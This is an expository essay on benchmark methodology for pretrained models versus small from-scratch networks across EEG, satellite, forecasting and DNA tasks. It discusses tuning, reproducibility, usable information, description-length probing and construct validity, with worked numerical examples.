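A pretrained model's gain over a from-scratch copy of itself doesn't measure its lead over a small network. In the October 2026 EEG evaluation, one pretrained model beat its from-scratch copy by far more than it beat EEGNet, a small network. Chen and colleagues conclude that pretrained models can outperform supervised ones even when labels are limited, but their experiment with fewer labels compared each model only with a randomly initialized copy of itself.

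More pretraining data also helped. Chen and colleagues pretrained REVE's architecture six times, on between 600 and 30,000 hours of EEG. Fine-tuned scores rose by 6.7 points when models were tested on people they had trained on and by 4.2 points on new people, or about 1.2 and 0.7 points for each doubling of the data. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues had found that pretraining a small version of REVE on real EEG helped no more than pretraining it on scrambled EEG. Repeating their test on the 30,000-hour version would show whether this is still true with more data.

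Larger models did not consistently do better. The smaller versions of REVE and ST-EEGFormer outperformed the larger ones on non-bipolar recordings. Chen and colleagues did not vary size alone, so the larger models may have done worse because of how they were trained.

### Why other EEG studies found smaller gains

The October evaluation mostly froze its models, which explains part of the contrast. But even after fine-tuning, the average gain there was only about 3 points, compared with 8 in EEG-Arena.

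The choice of models probably explains some of the remaining difference. The October evaluation did not include REVE, which gained a lot from pretraining in Maye-Lasserre and colleagues' tests. Window length may matter too. The October evaluation used five-second windows on its main tasks, while EEG-Arena allows for each model's own preprocessing and input requirements. Neither study varied window length alone, so its effect is unknown.

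A third benchmark, *NeuralBench* (Banville, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2026), falls between the two. It compares six fine-tuned pretrained models with eight small networks trained from scratch on 36 tasks. When each task used one dataset, the pretrained models REVE, LaBraM and LUNA had the best average ranks. With all 94 datasets, CTNet, one of the small networks, overtook LUNA for third place. CTNet has about 150,000 weights, compared with REVE's 69 million. Banville and colleagues describe the pretrained models' overall advantage as marginal.

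Pretrained models stood out on the hardest tasks, such as identifying the sentence, speech or video that a person was taking in. Small networks won some of the clinical tasks and some of those based on responses to single events. For responses to flickering lights, pretrained models mostly led on two datasets and small networks on a third, while hand-made features beat all or most other methods on three more.

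Banville and colleagues trained nearly every model with the same recipe, including the same learning rate. They left out techniques that some developers use when fine-tuning their own models, such as lower learning rates for the early layers. This may have reduced the pretrained models' lead. But they also kept results where a model had seen the test dataset in pretraining, which should favour pretrained models if it has any effect.

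BIOT's results show how much the setup can matter. It had the best average ranks on bipolar recordings in EEG-Arena but did poorly in NeuralBench. For NeuralBench, Banville and colleagues added a layer to convert other channel layouts into the one BIOT takes as input, and replaced its large output network with a linear one. They suspect that both changes hurt its performance.

### What happens when both sides are tuned

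The main text of the EEG-Arena paper doesn't describe a search for each baseline's best settings. In *EEG-FM-Audit*, Wang, Yang and Coyle (2026) tested how much such a search matters, using four pretrained models and five small networks. They chose the small networks' architectures and training settings with ASHA, the search tool Xu and colleagues used. For the pretrained models, whose architectures are fixed, they tried a small grid of training settings. The table gives the best balanced accuracy in each group.

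| Dataset and window length | Small networks, default | Pretrained, default | Small networks, tuned | Pretrained, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUAB, normal or abnormal EEG (10 s) | 0.800 | 0.803 | 0.797 | 0.808 |
| TUEV, six kinds of event (5 s) | 0.426 | 0.537 | 0.486 | 0.562 |
| SEED-IV, four emotions (4 s) | 0.363 | 0.308 | 0.369 | 0.389 |
| BCI IV-2b, left or right hand (2 s) | 0.658 | 0.645 | 0.680 | 0.610 |

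On BCI IV-2b, EEGNet scored 0.498 with default settings, which is no better than guessing between two answers. If the untuned EEGNet had been the only baseline, the best pretrained model would have appeared 15 points better than a small network. After tuning, EEGNet reached 0.680 and beat every pretrained model, tuned or not.

Tuning did not always help the small networks more. On SEED-IV, the small networks led with default settings, but the pretrained model EEGPT led after tuning. On TUEV, the pretrained models led by 11 points before tuning and still led by 8 after it.

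The pretrained models had their largest lead on TUEV. TUEV and TUAB have the longest windows, but they are also by far the largest datasets, and they come from the hospital archive that developers used to pretrain many EEG models. Any of these three factors could explain why the pretrained models did well there.

### Pretraining on the task's own data

A from-scratch control measures the total benefit of pretraining, but some of that benefit may not require a large general dataset. Wang and colleagues tested this by pretraining the models only on the recordings in each task's training set, without the labels, before fine-tuning them as usual. On TUEV, full pretraining raised EEGPT's score by 0.148 over no pretraining. Pretraining on TUEV alone raised it by almost exactly as much, so the outside data added almost nothing. LaBraM and NeuroLM, however, scored 0.152 and 0.102 lower without the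 outside data. On the two smaller datasets, all four models did worse without it.

An earlier example comes from Long Range Arena, a benchmark of tasks with inputs thousands of symbols or pixels long. Transformers had scored far below newer designs called state space models when researchers trained both from random weights. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) first trained the models to fill in hidden parts of each task's own inputs, using no outside data. Ordinary transformers then roughly matched S4, a leading state space model. Training from random weights had greatly exaggerated the difference between the architectures.

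Some of the 8.2-point gain in EEG-Arena might therefore have been possible with the task's own recordings alone, but probably not all of it, since REVE kept improving as Chen and colleagues added outside data.

### Mapping ice with a tenth of the labels

*Cryo-Bench* (Kaushik, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 pretrained models on six satellite datasets of glaciers, glacial lakes, sea ice and ice shelves. The models assign a class to every pixel. The score for each class is the area that both the model and the labels assign to it, divided by the area that either assigns to it. The main baseline is a U-Net with 15 million weights, trained from scratch.

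| How the pretrained models were used | U-Net, average score | Best pretrained model | Pretrained models above the U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, all labels | 69.3 | TerraMind, 67.9 | 0 of 13 |
| Frozen, 10% of labels | 59.7 | DOFA, 63.4 | 5 of 13 |
| Fine-tuned, same learning rate for all | 69.3 | GFM-Swin, 68.0 | 0 of 13 |
| Fine-tuned, learning rate chosen for each | 69.3 | TerraMind, 70.9 | 4 of 13 |

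No pretrained model beat the U-Net when fine-tuned with a single learning rate. When Kaushik and colleagues tried four rates and chose the best by validation score, four models beat the U-Net, one by only 0.01.

The U-Net's 69.3 in the last row is its score at the default learning rate. If its rate is also chosen by validation score, its average falls to 67.7, and seven pretrained models beat it. Nearly all of this drop comes from sea ice, where the rate chosen on a validation set of only 51 scenes lowered the U-Net's score by 8.7 points. Without sea ice, five pretrained models beat the U-Net whichever way its rate is chosen, and the best leads by about three points.

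With a tenth of the labels, the pretrained models kept 92.5% of their full-label score on average, and the U-Net kept 86.1%. Sea ice distorts these figures too, because several models scored higher on it with a tenth of the labels than with all of them. One rose from 12.7 to 23.7. Without sea ice, the pretrained models kept 91.7% and the U-Net kept 88.4%, so the difference is about half as large.

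The share of its score that a model keeps also makes weak models look better than they are. With a tenth of the labels, S12-DINO kept 94.6% of its score but was still five points below the U-Net. The best pretrained models did have an advantage, but it depended on the task. On glacier fronts, with about 50 training images, the U-Net fell from 59.8 to 36.5, while RemoteCLIP scored 55.0. On glacier debris, with about 150 images, the U-Net still had the highest score.

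The U-Net had some advantages unrelated to pretraining. It used every available band and processed each image whole, while the pretrained models processed smaller windows and often received fewer bands.

### Does pretraining help more with few labels or with many?

In EEG-Arena, pretraining helped more as the number of labels grew, but in Cryo-Bench, the pretrained models did better relative to the baseline when there were fewer labels. One difference is that Chen and colleagues used the labels in EEG-Arena to train whole networks, while Kaushik and colleagues froze the pretrained models in Cryo-Bench's 10%-label experiment, so the labels only had to train the part that draws the map. Freezing can't fully explain the Cryo-Bench result, though, because Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their pretrained models and also found that most of them improved relative to the baseline when labels were cut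 to a fifth.

Both trends could be parts of the same curve. As a made-up example, suppose that pretraining helps as much as having ten times as many labels, on a task where guessing scores 50% and no model can exceed 90%.

| Labels | From scratch, accuracy % | Pretrained, accuracy % | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 52 | 2 |
| 100 | 52 | 70 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 88 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 88 | 90 | 2 |
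| 100,000 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The gain would grow with more labels in a study using 10 to 100 labels, and shrink in one using 1,000 to 100,000. EEG is noisy and varies a lot between people, so many EEG tasks may be in the upper part of the table, while the satellite tasks may be further down.

This doesn't fit all the EEG evidence. In Maye-Lasserre and colleagues' tests, pretraining still clearly helped REVE when there were only 32 labels per class. Wang and colleagues found the most consistent gains on their smallest dataset, where removing pretraining made all four models worse. The training schedule may explain some of the disagreement over how the number of labels affects the benefit of pretraining. If Chen and colleagues kept the number of passes through the data fixed, a network trained on 2% of the labels would have had a fiftieth as many weight updates as one trained on all of them,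 perhaps too few to make use of its pretrained weights. Repeating the experiment with a fixed number of updates would test this.

### Satellite images beyond red, green and blue

Many satellites record infrared and other bands as well as the three visible colours. In *geo-eval-harness*, Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) tested 100 models with the same procedures, some pretrained on satellite data and others on ordinary photographs. DINOv3, a model pretrained on images from the web, had the best average rank on segmentation, even though some tasks included bands it couldn't use.

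Specialised models did better where bands beyond visible colours mattered. On four classification datasets, OlmoEarth averaged 78.4 using all the bands, while the best model limited to visible colours averaged 75.8. On a flood-mapping task, a version of OlmoEarth scored 88.8 and DINOv3 scored 76.3. When general models were given the extra bands through an adapted input layer, 49 of 53 scored lower.

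Some of the improvement comes from the bands themselves. Lehmann and colleagues included a baseline of random convolutional filters with no pretraining. On the same four datasets, its average rises by nearly 12 points, from 53.7 with visible colours to 65.5 with all bands. OlmoEarth still leads it by 13 points with all bands, so pretraining clearly helps. But on TreeSatAI, which tests the recognition of tree species, the random filters scored 64.2 and TerraMind, the best of the listed pretrained models, scored 64.6. The benchmark has no small networks trained from scratch, so we can't tell from it whether specialised models would beat a tuned network of this kind.

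It also can't reliably separate the leading models. Lehmann and colleagues compared every pair of the ten best classification models on each dataset, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped in 73% of the pairs. They point out that overlap doesn't prove two models are equally good. The models are tested on the same images, so one can be consistently slightly better even when the intervals overlap. A paired test, like the one Kaushik and colleagues used to compare the U-Net with TerraMind, can detect such a difference. Their U-Net led by only 1.5 points, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.9 to 2.0.

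### Forecasting in 2025 and 2026

Pretrained forecasters have changed a lot since Xu and colleagues compared them with Auto-AR, their tuned linear model. One of the main benchmarks is now GIFT-Eval, which *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes as 144,000 time series in 23 datasets from seven domains. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) uses it to compare recent models with several simple rules. The seasonal naive rule repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle, such as the same hour yesterday. The table shows errors relative to that rule on short forecasts, across eight categories.

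| Model | Lowest relative error | Highest relative error |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 3.0 | 0.506 | 0.698 |
| Toto 2.0 | 0.529 | 0.705 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.520 | 0.711 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drift (continues the average change) | 0.805 | 1.418 |
| Linear trend (extends a straight line) | 1.108 | 2.040 |

The pretrained models' errors are 29% to 49% lower than the seasonal naive rule's, a much larger gap than the gaps between the pretrained models. But none of these rules is a strong baseline, and extending a straight line is much cruder than Auto-AR.

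*Super-Linear* (2025) indirectly suggests how a tuned linear model might do on GIFT-Eval. Its forecaster, which combines several linear models and has 2.5 million weights, had 16% lower error there than TTM and did about as well as much larger transformers. Super-Linear is pretrained, so this result supports linear forecasting but isn't evidence against pretraining. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Auto-AR's average error was about 2% higher than TTM's. If the gap were similar on GIFT-Eval, Auto-AR would now be well behind the best pretrained models. This is a guess until someone runs Auto-AR on GIFT-Eval, because the datasets are different and model rankings can change between benchmarks.

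Small differences between the leading forecasters are weak evidence that one is better than another. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) compares its own model with Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and Timer-S1 on 97 GIFT-Eval cases. The average errors differed by at most 2%, and every 95% interval for the difference included zero. Removing 23 cases that overlapped with other data did not change the result.

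### When the same model gets different scores

All these comparisons assume that a model's score is reasonably stable across studies. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, checked this in 152 papers on satellite-image models. They found 252 cases where at least two papers reported scores for the same model on the same benchmark, with the same metric and general method. In 47 cases the scores differed by at least 5 points, and in 18 by at least 10. For the model CROMA on a dataset of cashew plantations, one paper reported 30.1 and another 62.2.

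The papers often don't give enough detail to explain such differences. Corley and colleagues suggest that some researchers used different data splits, bands or decoders, or tuned a rival's model less than its developers had. Most of the repeated scores agree, with a median difference of 0.1 points. But changing the random seed alone typically moves a score by about a point, so many of the matching scores were probably copied from earlier papers rather than measured again.

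Small choices in a study's setup can affect scores more than the choice of model. Lehmann and colleagues found that how they rescaled pixel values changed scores by up to 37.5 points, and by 1.8 on average. The mean scores of their five best models for visible colours were within 1.2 points of each other.

Even the order of the training examples can change a ranking. BEND, a benchmark for DNA models, stores most of its examples in the order they occur along the chromosomes and shuffles them only within a small buffer. *Same Model, Better Performance* (Greco and Rawlik, 2025) examines a BEND task that involves predicting methylation, a chemical mark on DNA. The task has 959,039 training examples and a buffer of 200. Over a third of neighbouring examples overlap, typically by 90% of their length, so the network trains on batches of near-duplicates.

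Greco and Rawlik shuffled all the examples before storing them and ran the task again.

| Model | AUROC, original order | AUROC, shuffled first |
|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | 0.868 | 0.900 |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.893 | 0.910 |
| ResNet-LM | 0.890 | 0.919 |

ResNet-LM, BEND's own baseline, moved from just behind DNABERT-2 to first place. All three models are pretrained, so this result doesn't show an advantage for training from scratch. On another task, gene finding, removing the shuffle buffer lowered HyenaDNA's MCC from 0.115 to 0.076, but only to 0.108 when the data had been shuffled first. Larger representations need more memory, so a lab short of memory might use a smaller buffer for a larger model. Greco and Rawlik warn that the larger model could then score worse simply because its training data were less well shuffled.

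## What does a baseline's win show about the benchmark?

When a small network beats a pretrained model, the result contradicts the prediction that the model with the better representation will score higher. Psychologists have long had the same problem with personality tests. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes three ways to interpret a failed prediction: the test may not measure the trait, the theory about the trait may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Similarly, a benchmark may not measure representation quality, pretraining may not have produced a good representation, or the researchers may have compared the models badly, and the win alone doesn't show which of these happened.

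### Seven explanations

Researchers can check more specific explanations with further experiments.

| Explanation | Observation that would set it apart |
|---|---|
| The task needs only simple features | A classifier using a few hand-made features scores about as high as both models, and still does on data that other people collected differently |
| The labels are noisy, or scores are near their ceiling | A second group of experts, or a repeat of the measurement, agrees with the labels no more often than the models do |
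| The metric rewards the wrong thing | A real repeat of the experiment scores no better than a trivial predictor |
| The dataset contains a shortcut | The baseline's score collapses when researchers remove one cue without changing the right answers |
| Pretraining learned nothing useful for the task | Pretrained weights do no better than random ones with any readout, any fine-tuning method or any number of labels, although a network trained on the labels does well |
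| The adaptation method failed to use what pretraining learned | A different layer, readout or fine-tuning method lifts the same pretrained weights well above random ones |
| One side had better tuning | The lead disappears when both sides get the same number of trials |

Several of these can be true at once. The small network's architecture may also suit the data better. Researchers can check this by training the pretrained model's architecture from scratch.

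Random mistakes in the test labels can hide a pretrained model's lead over a baseline, but they can put the weaker model ahead only by luck. Suppose a task has two possible answers and one in ten test labels is wrong at random. A model that is always right scores 90%, and a model that is right 97% of the time scores 87.6% (0.97 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.1), so the gap shrinks only from 3 points to 2.4. With three labels in ten wrong, it shrinks to 1.2 points, which would be hard to detect with 1,000 test examples. A clear win for the baseline therefore needs another explanation, such as labelling mistakes that follow a pattern the baseline can learn.

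A ceiling can also be far below 100%. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models, from conventional statistics to machine learning, that used survey data from more than 4,200 families to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the training average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for lay-offs. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, calling these scores the limit of what anyone could predict requires evidence that the models were diverse enough, the dataset was large enough and the survey measured the relevant features. If a small network and a pretrained model tie at a low score, calling that score a ceiling requires the same kind of evidence.

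### Information that a model can use

Let X be the input, Y the label and f(X) the representation that a pretrained model with fixed weights computes from X. Mutual information, I(Y; X), is the number of bits that someone with unlimited computing power could learn about Y from X. By a theorem called the data processing inequality,

I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Anyone who has X can compute the representation f(X), so f(X) can't contain information about Y that X lacks. The pretrained weights do contain knowledge from other data, but it is knowledge of how to process X. As Whitney and colleagues point out, the raw data therefore always has at least as much mutual information with Y as the best representation does.

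So a representation can help only by making the information easier to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages. Decrypting a message adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it makes the message far more useful to a reader. They measure this with a set V of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regressions. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average of −log₂ q(Y | X) for any predictor q in the set, where q(Y | X) is the probability that q gives to the correct label. H_V(Y) is the lowest average for predictors that don't see the input. The usable information is

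I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals mutual information. If V is more limited, processing the input can increase it.

For example, let X be three random bits, and let the label be 1 when exactly one of the first two bits is 1. A hypothetical pretrained model turns X into a one-bit representation that matches the label for seven of the eight inputs. For the eighth, the label is 1 but the representation is 0.

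| Input to the predictor | Total information, bits | Usable by logistic regression | Usable by a small network that can represent the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three raw bits | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pretrained representation | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The raw bits determine the label completely, but logistic regression on them can do no better on this measure than always giving both answers a probability of ½. When the representation is 1, the label is always 1. When it is 0, which happens for five of the eight inputs, the label is 1 for one of those five, leaving 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Using the representation therefore lowers logistic regression's average uncertainty from 1 bit to 5/8 × 0.72 = 0.45 bits, so the usable information is 0.55 bits.

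This pretrained model discarded almost half of the information, but it made the rest usable by a very simple classifier. With enough labels, a small network trained on the raw bits would still beat the pretrained model. That would show that the small network can use the raw input, but it wouldn't show that pretraining was useless.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, estimate usable information by fine-tuning a model twice, once with the inputs and once with blanks, and comparing the probabilities that it gives to the correct labels. They also do this for single examples:

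PVI(x → y) = log₂ q(y | x) − log₂ q₀(y)

Here q is the model that sees the input and q₀ is the one that sees a blank. A negative value means the input made the recorded label seem less likely. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, "Cynthia chewed." has the label "ungrammatical" and a value of about −3.5. BERT gave that label less than a tenth as much probability when it saw the sentence as when it saw a blank. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring examples in CoLA and in SNLI, the sentence-inference dataset, had wrong labels. Checking these examples first is an easy way to look for label noise, although some will be correctly labeled but difficult.

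The same method shows which parts of the input matter. In a popular hate-speech dataset, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 50 potentially offensive words held most of the information that BERT could use, so a simple word-list classifier would probably do well too. Those words are a shortcut if the dataset's users also want to detect hate speech that avoids them, and a legitimate feature otherwise.

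### Did pretraining fail, or did the readout?

A pretrained model can lose to a baseline and still contain information that the baseline lacks. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, imagine a representation that identifies a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it. Most words aren't ambiguous, so the representation would do worse than a list of each word's usual part of speech, even though it would contain the information about ambiguous words that the list lacks.

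Their method therefore gives a probe the baseline features B and the representation together, and subtracts the score with the baseline features alone:

gain = s([B, f(X)]) − s([B, 0])

They tried this on ELMo, a pretrained recurrent language model, using its plain word vectors as the baseline. In an ordinary comparison, ELMo's first layer had 0.04 bits more usable information about part of speech than its second. When the probe also received the word vectors, the difference fell to 0.02 bits. About half of the second layer's apparent deficit was information that the word vectors already supplied.

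After a baseline wins, researchers could add the pretrained representation to the small network's final features. If this helps more than adding the same number of features from a network with random weights, the pretrained model learned something that the small network did not. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues made a similar comparison for EEG, using classical features, and found that pretraining usually added very little.

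Training error can help show whether the adaptation method failed. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) compares a probe's training error with that of the same architecture trained entirely on the labels. If the probe's error is much higher, the representation doesn't contain the necessary information in a form the probe can use. The information may still be there, since a representation can encode a label in a highly nonlinear way, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes. A more flexible probe or fine-tuning might recover it. But if the probe fits the training examples and does badly on new ones, more labels or a simpler probe would probably help.

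### Why models can tie with many labels and differ with few

Usable information depends on the best predictor in V, not on how many labels it takes to find it. Two models can therefore have equal usable information even if one needs far fewer labels to learn. In an invented example, a frozen pretrained model and a small network both reach 91% accuracy with 1,600 labels.

| Training labels | Pretrained model, accuracy % | Small network, accuracy % | Labels to send next | Pretrained model, bits | Small network, bits |
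|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 85 | 60 | 100 | 61 | 97 |
| 200 | 88 | 70 | 200 | 106 | 176 |
| 400 | 90 | 82 | 400 | 188 | 272 |
| 800 | 91 | 89 | 800 | 349 | 400 |
| 1,600 | 91 | 91 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1,600 | 804 | 1,045 |

Two models could tie on a benchmark that provides 1,600 training labels but differ by 25 points when trained on only 100. They could also tie at 100 labels and be far apart at 1,600, and real benchmarks have shown both trends.

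The last three columns show how description-length probing combines the whole curve into one number. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine two people who both have the inputs, only one of whom has the labels. That person must send the labels to the other in as few bits as possible. They start with a block of labels sent without any model. Both then train the same predictor on these labels and use its probabilities to encode the next block, because a label that the predictor considers likely takes fewer bits. They retrain after each block. The total length is

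L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ q_i(next block of labels | their inputs)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and q_i is the predictor trained on everything sent so far. The table assumes that the predictor is equally confident about every example and that its confidence matches its accuracy. At 85% accuracy, each label then costs 0.61 bits. The pretrained model needs 804 bits and the small network 1,045, despite their equal final accuracy. Neither total includes the cost of the pretrained weights, which is reasonable for someone who can simply download them.

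Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that kept its word vectors but had random weights in every later layer. These are the results for the first layer after the word vectors:

| Task | Pretrained, accuracy % | Random, accuracy % | Pretrained, kilobits | Random, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 192 | 294 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4 | 77.6 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Named entities | 95.0 | 93.5 | 27 | 35 |
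| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 92.9 | 90.7 | 51 | 65 |

On part of speech, the random copy's accuracy was only 2.1 points lower, but its error rate was nearly twice as high, which makes its 53% longer code less striking. On named entities, the errors and the code length both rose by about 30%. Comparing error rates would have revealed much of the difference without a new method.

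Description length is more useful when accuracy ranks tasks in the wrong order. In another test, Voita and Titov used a task that gives each word an arbitrary tag, so a probe can only memorise the tags. With ELMo's word vectors, the probe was 96.3% accurate on the arbitrary tags and 93.7% accurate on real parts of speech. But the description length was 302 kilobits for the arbitrary tags and 173 for the real ones, because the probe needed many more examples to learn the arbitrary tags.

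The total code length still depends on how many labels there are to send. Whitney and colleagues showed this with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With 60 labels, the shortest code came from a network trained to compress and reconstruct the digits. With 31,936 labels, it came from a network pretrained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They also counted how many labels each representation needed to bring the prediction error (log loss) down to 0.1. The network pretrained on CIFAR-10 needed about 3,400, and the raw pixels needed about 31,900. Pretraining therefore reduced the labels needed by a factor of about nine, a measure much closer to what people mean by representation quality than a score on the full dataset.

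### Valid for which conclusion?

Cronbach and Meehl argue that researchers validate an inference from a test, not the test itself. The same score can therefore support one conclusion but not another.

Xu, Gupta and colleagues tuned a convolutional network that beat the 500-million-weight multispecies Nucleotide Transformer on eight of ten histone marks in yeast. A biologist with thousands of labelled yeast sequences can reasonably conclude that a convolutional network is a good choice for predicting those marks, and the task is valid for that purpose. But the same scores are poor evidence that the Nucleotide Transformer has a worse representation, because the convolutional network learned its features from the task's labels and researchers would have to train it again for the next task.

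*The Benchmarking Epistemology* explains that broader conclusions need more assumptions. To predict performance on similar data, researchers need a large enough random sample that is independent of the model. To predict performance on other benchmarks, they also need evidence that scores hold up when the data or the metric changes. When researchers recreated the test set of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. ImageNet scores are therefore better evidence of which model is more accurate than of how accurate a model will be on other data.

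Researchers can test whether a benchmark measures representation quality by comparing its results with those of other benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two standard criteria from psychology. Tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Tasks that supposedly measure the same kind of representation quality should therefore rank pretrained models similarly by their gains over copies with random weights. If a task ranks the pretrained models in the same order as their random-weight copies, it may mostly be measuring their architectures.

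Benchmark designers often don't provide such evidence. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, while only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They consider GSM8K, a set of school word problems, generally valid for measuring school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. Inferring that a model understands DNA because it predicts histone marks calls for similar caution.

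### How much should one win change anyone's mind?

Suppose a small network beats a pretrained model on one task. For simplicity, assume that exactly one of three things is true: the task is a poor test of pretraining, this model's pretraining is poor, or neither. Using invented numbers, suppose their initial probabilities are 30%, 30% and 40%, and that the small network would win 60% of the time in either of the first two cases and 20% of the time in the third, perhaps through better tuning.

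By Bayes' rule, the new probability that the task is a poor test is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.44 ≈ 0.41

The baseline's win raises the probability that the benchmark is flawed from 30% to 41%, but it raises the probability that pretraining is poor by just as much. Further results can show which explanation is right.

| Evidence | Task is a poor test, % | This model's pretraining is poor, % | Neither, % |
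|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| One win | 41 | 41 | 18 |
| The small network also beats four other pretrained models on this task | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| The same pretrained model also loses on four other tasks | 1 | 98 | 1 |

The last two rows assume that each extra win has a 60% chance if it shares the suspected cause and a 20% chance otherwise, and that the extra wins are independent. In practice they often aren't, because four pretrained models may share training data, or one team may have tuned them all badly. If the four extra wins on the same task count as only one, the probability that the task is a poor test falls from 98% to 67.5%.

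The variety of a baseline's wins matters as well as their number. Cronbach and Meehl similarly argue that successful predictions about very different things support a psychological test more than repeated predictions about similar ones. Five wins reported by different teams, over different pretrained models and tuning methods, would be much better evidence against a task than five wins in one paper.

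### Is the benchmark invalid, or is the model bad?

A benchmark can be valid even if a simple model wins it. If pretraining doesn't help with a task, an accurate benchmark has to show that. A set of tasks that simple models could never win would be biased towards pretraining.

A task is a poor test of representation quality if good pretrained models, copies of them with random weights, and small networks all tie at every label budget, or if the winner depends on a shortcut or a faulty metric. Researchers need to try several pretrained models before concluding that a task is a poor test. On the microscopy benchmark RxRx3-core, for example, the public models only tied with untrained networks, but two larger private ones did much better.

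The opposite claim, that the pretrained model is bad, needs evidence that the task is solvable and that the pretrained weights don't help. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues come close to providing this evidence for responses to single events. Training their small EEG model to reconstruct recordings gave poor results on these until they added a small loss term for predicting the labels. But this kind of pretraining isn't bad in general, since it helped considerably with sleep staging.

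Protein models show a similar mismatch. Li, Amini and colleagues (2024) ran 370 experiments on how pretrained protein models transfer to other tasks, and concluded in *Feature Reuse and Scaling* that current pretraining methods are a poor match for most of the models' applications. More data of the same kind may not fix this. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. The measure excludes content the learner can't predict, so a huge dataset could teach a model very little if most of it looks random.

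A model can also gain a lot from pretraining and still barely beat a small network. In Karpinsky and colleagues' experiments on yeast histone marks, pretraining raised DNABERT-2's average score by almost 14 points, which put it only one point ahead of ConvNova, a small convolutional network that had not been pretrained.

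## How should baselines decide which tasks a benchmark keeps?

When a small network beats a pretrained model on a task, the benchmark's designers can keep the task, drop it or report it separately. Task screening means making this choice by stated rules. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) screened 26 widely used DNA datasets for *In Search of Lost DNA Sequence Pretraining* and kept seven. One of their rules drops any dataset on which a simple network beats their pretrained model. The remaining datasets are useful for comparing ways of pretraining, but the rule removes the evidence that pretraining sometimes isn't worthwhile.

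### Two rules for DNA datasets

The first rule is about stability. Tang, Qi and colleagues repeated their experiments with three random seeds and calculated the seed spread on each dataset, σ_D, as a standard deviation. The logarithms of these spreads were roughly normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A dataset passes if

log σ_D < μ + σ

which here means a seed spread below 1.41 points.

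The second rule, called validity, has two parts. A pretrained model must beat simple networks trained from scratch, and its score must rise with the amount of pretraining data. The second part is met if a straight line fitted to the scores has a positive slope and an R² (the share of the variation that the line explains) above 0.4.

The pretrained model in these checks was DNABERT, a transformer that reads DNA in overlapping strings of six letters. The baselines were a two-layer convolutional network, a U-Net and a feed-forward network. The table shows scores, multiplied by 100, for the 13 datasets with published baseline scores. The column headings are out of order in a text version of the paper, so which scores belong to which dataset is inferred. The inferred matching reproduces the 7.9-point gap that the paper reports for one dataset and agrees with a second table of DNABERT's scores.

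| Dataset (metric) | Convolutional | U-Net | Feed-forward | DNABERT | DNABERT's lead over the best baseline | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CpG methylation (AUROC) | 80.2 | 85.3 | 77.2 | 89.7 | 4.4 | Yes |
| Histone marks, BEND (AUROC) | 71.2 | 70.2 | 68.0 | 76.8 | 5.6 | Yes |
| Enhancers Cohn (accuracy) | 68.7 | 60.9 | 66.7 | 71.7 | 3.0 | Yes |
| All promoters (AUROC) | 91.8 | 93.2 | 93.1 | 94.3 | 1.1 | Yes |
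| Promoters without a TATA box (AUROC) | 92.8 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 95.0 | 1.3 | Yes |
| H3K9me3 (MCC) | 22.6 | 25.9 | 9.7 | 31.9 | 6.0 | No |
| H4K20me1 (MCC) | 46.7 | 46.0 | 51.9 | 55.2 | 3.3 | No |
| H3K27ac (MCC) | 32.7 | 35.1 | 25.3 | 32.8 | −2.3 | No |
| Splice acceptors (AUROC) | 72.1 | 94.2 | 98.6 | 95.5 | −3.1 | No |
| Splice donors (AUROC) | 76.3 | 96.0 | 98.7 | 94.7 | −4.0 | No |
| Promoters with a TATA box (AUROC) | 89.4 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 91.8 | −5.8 | No |
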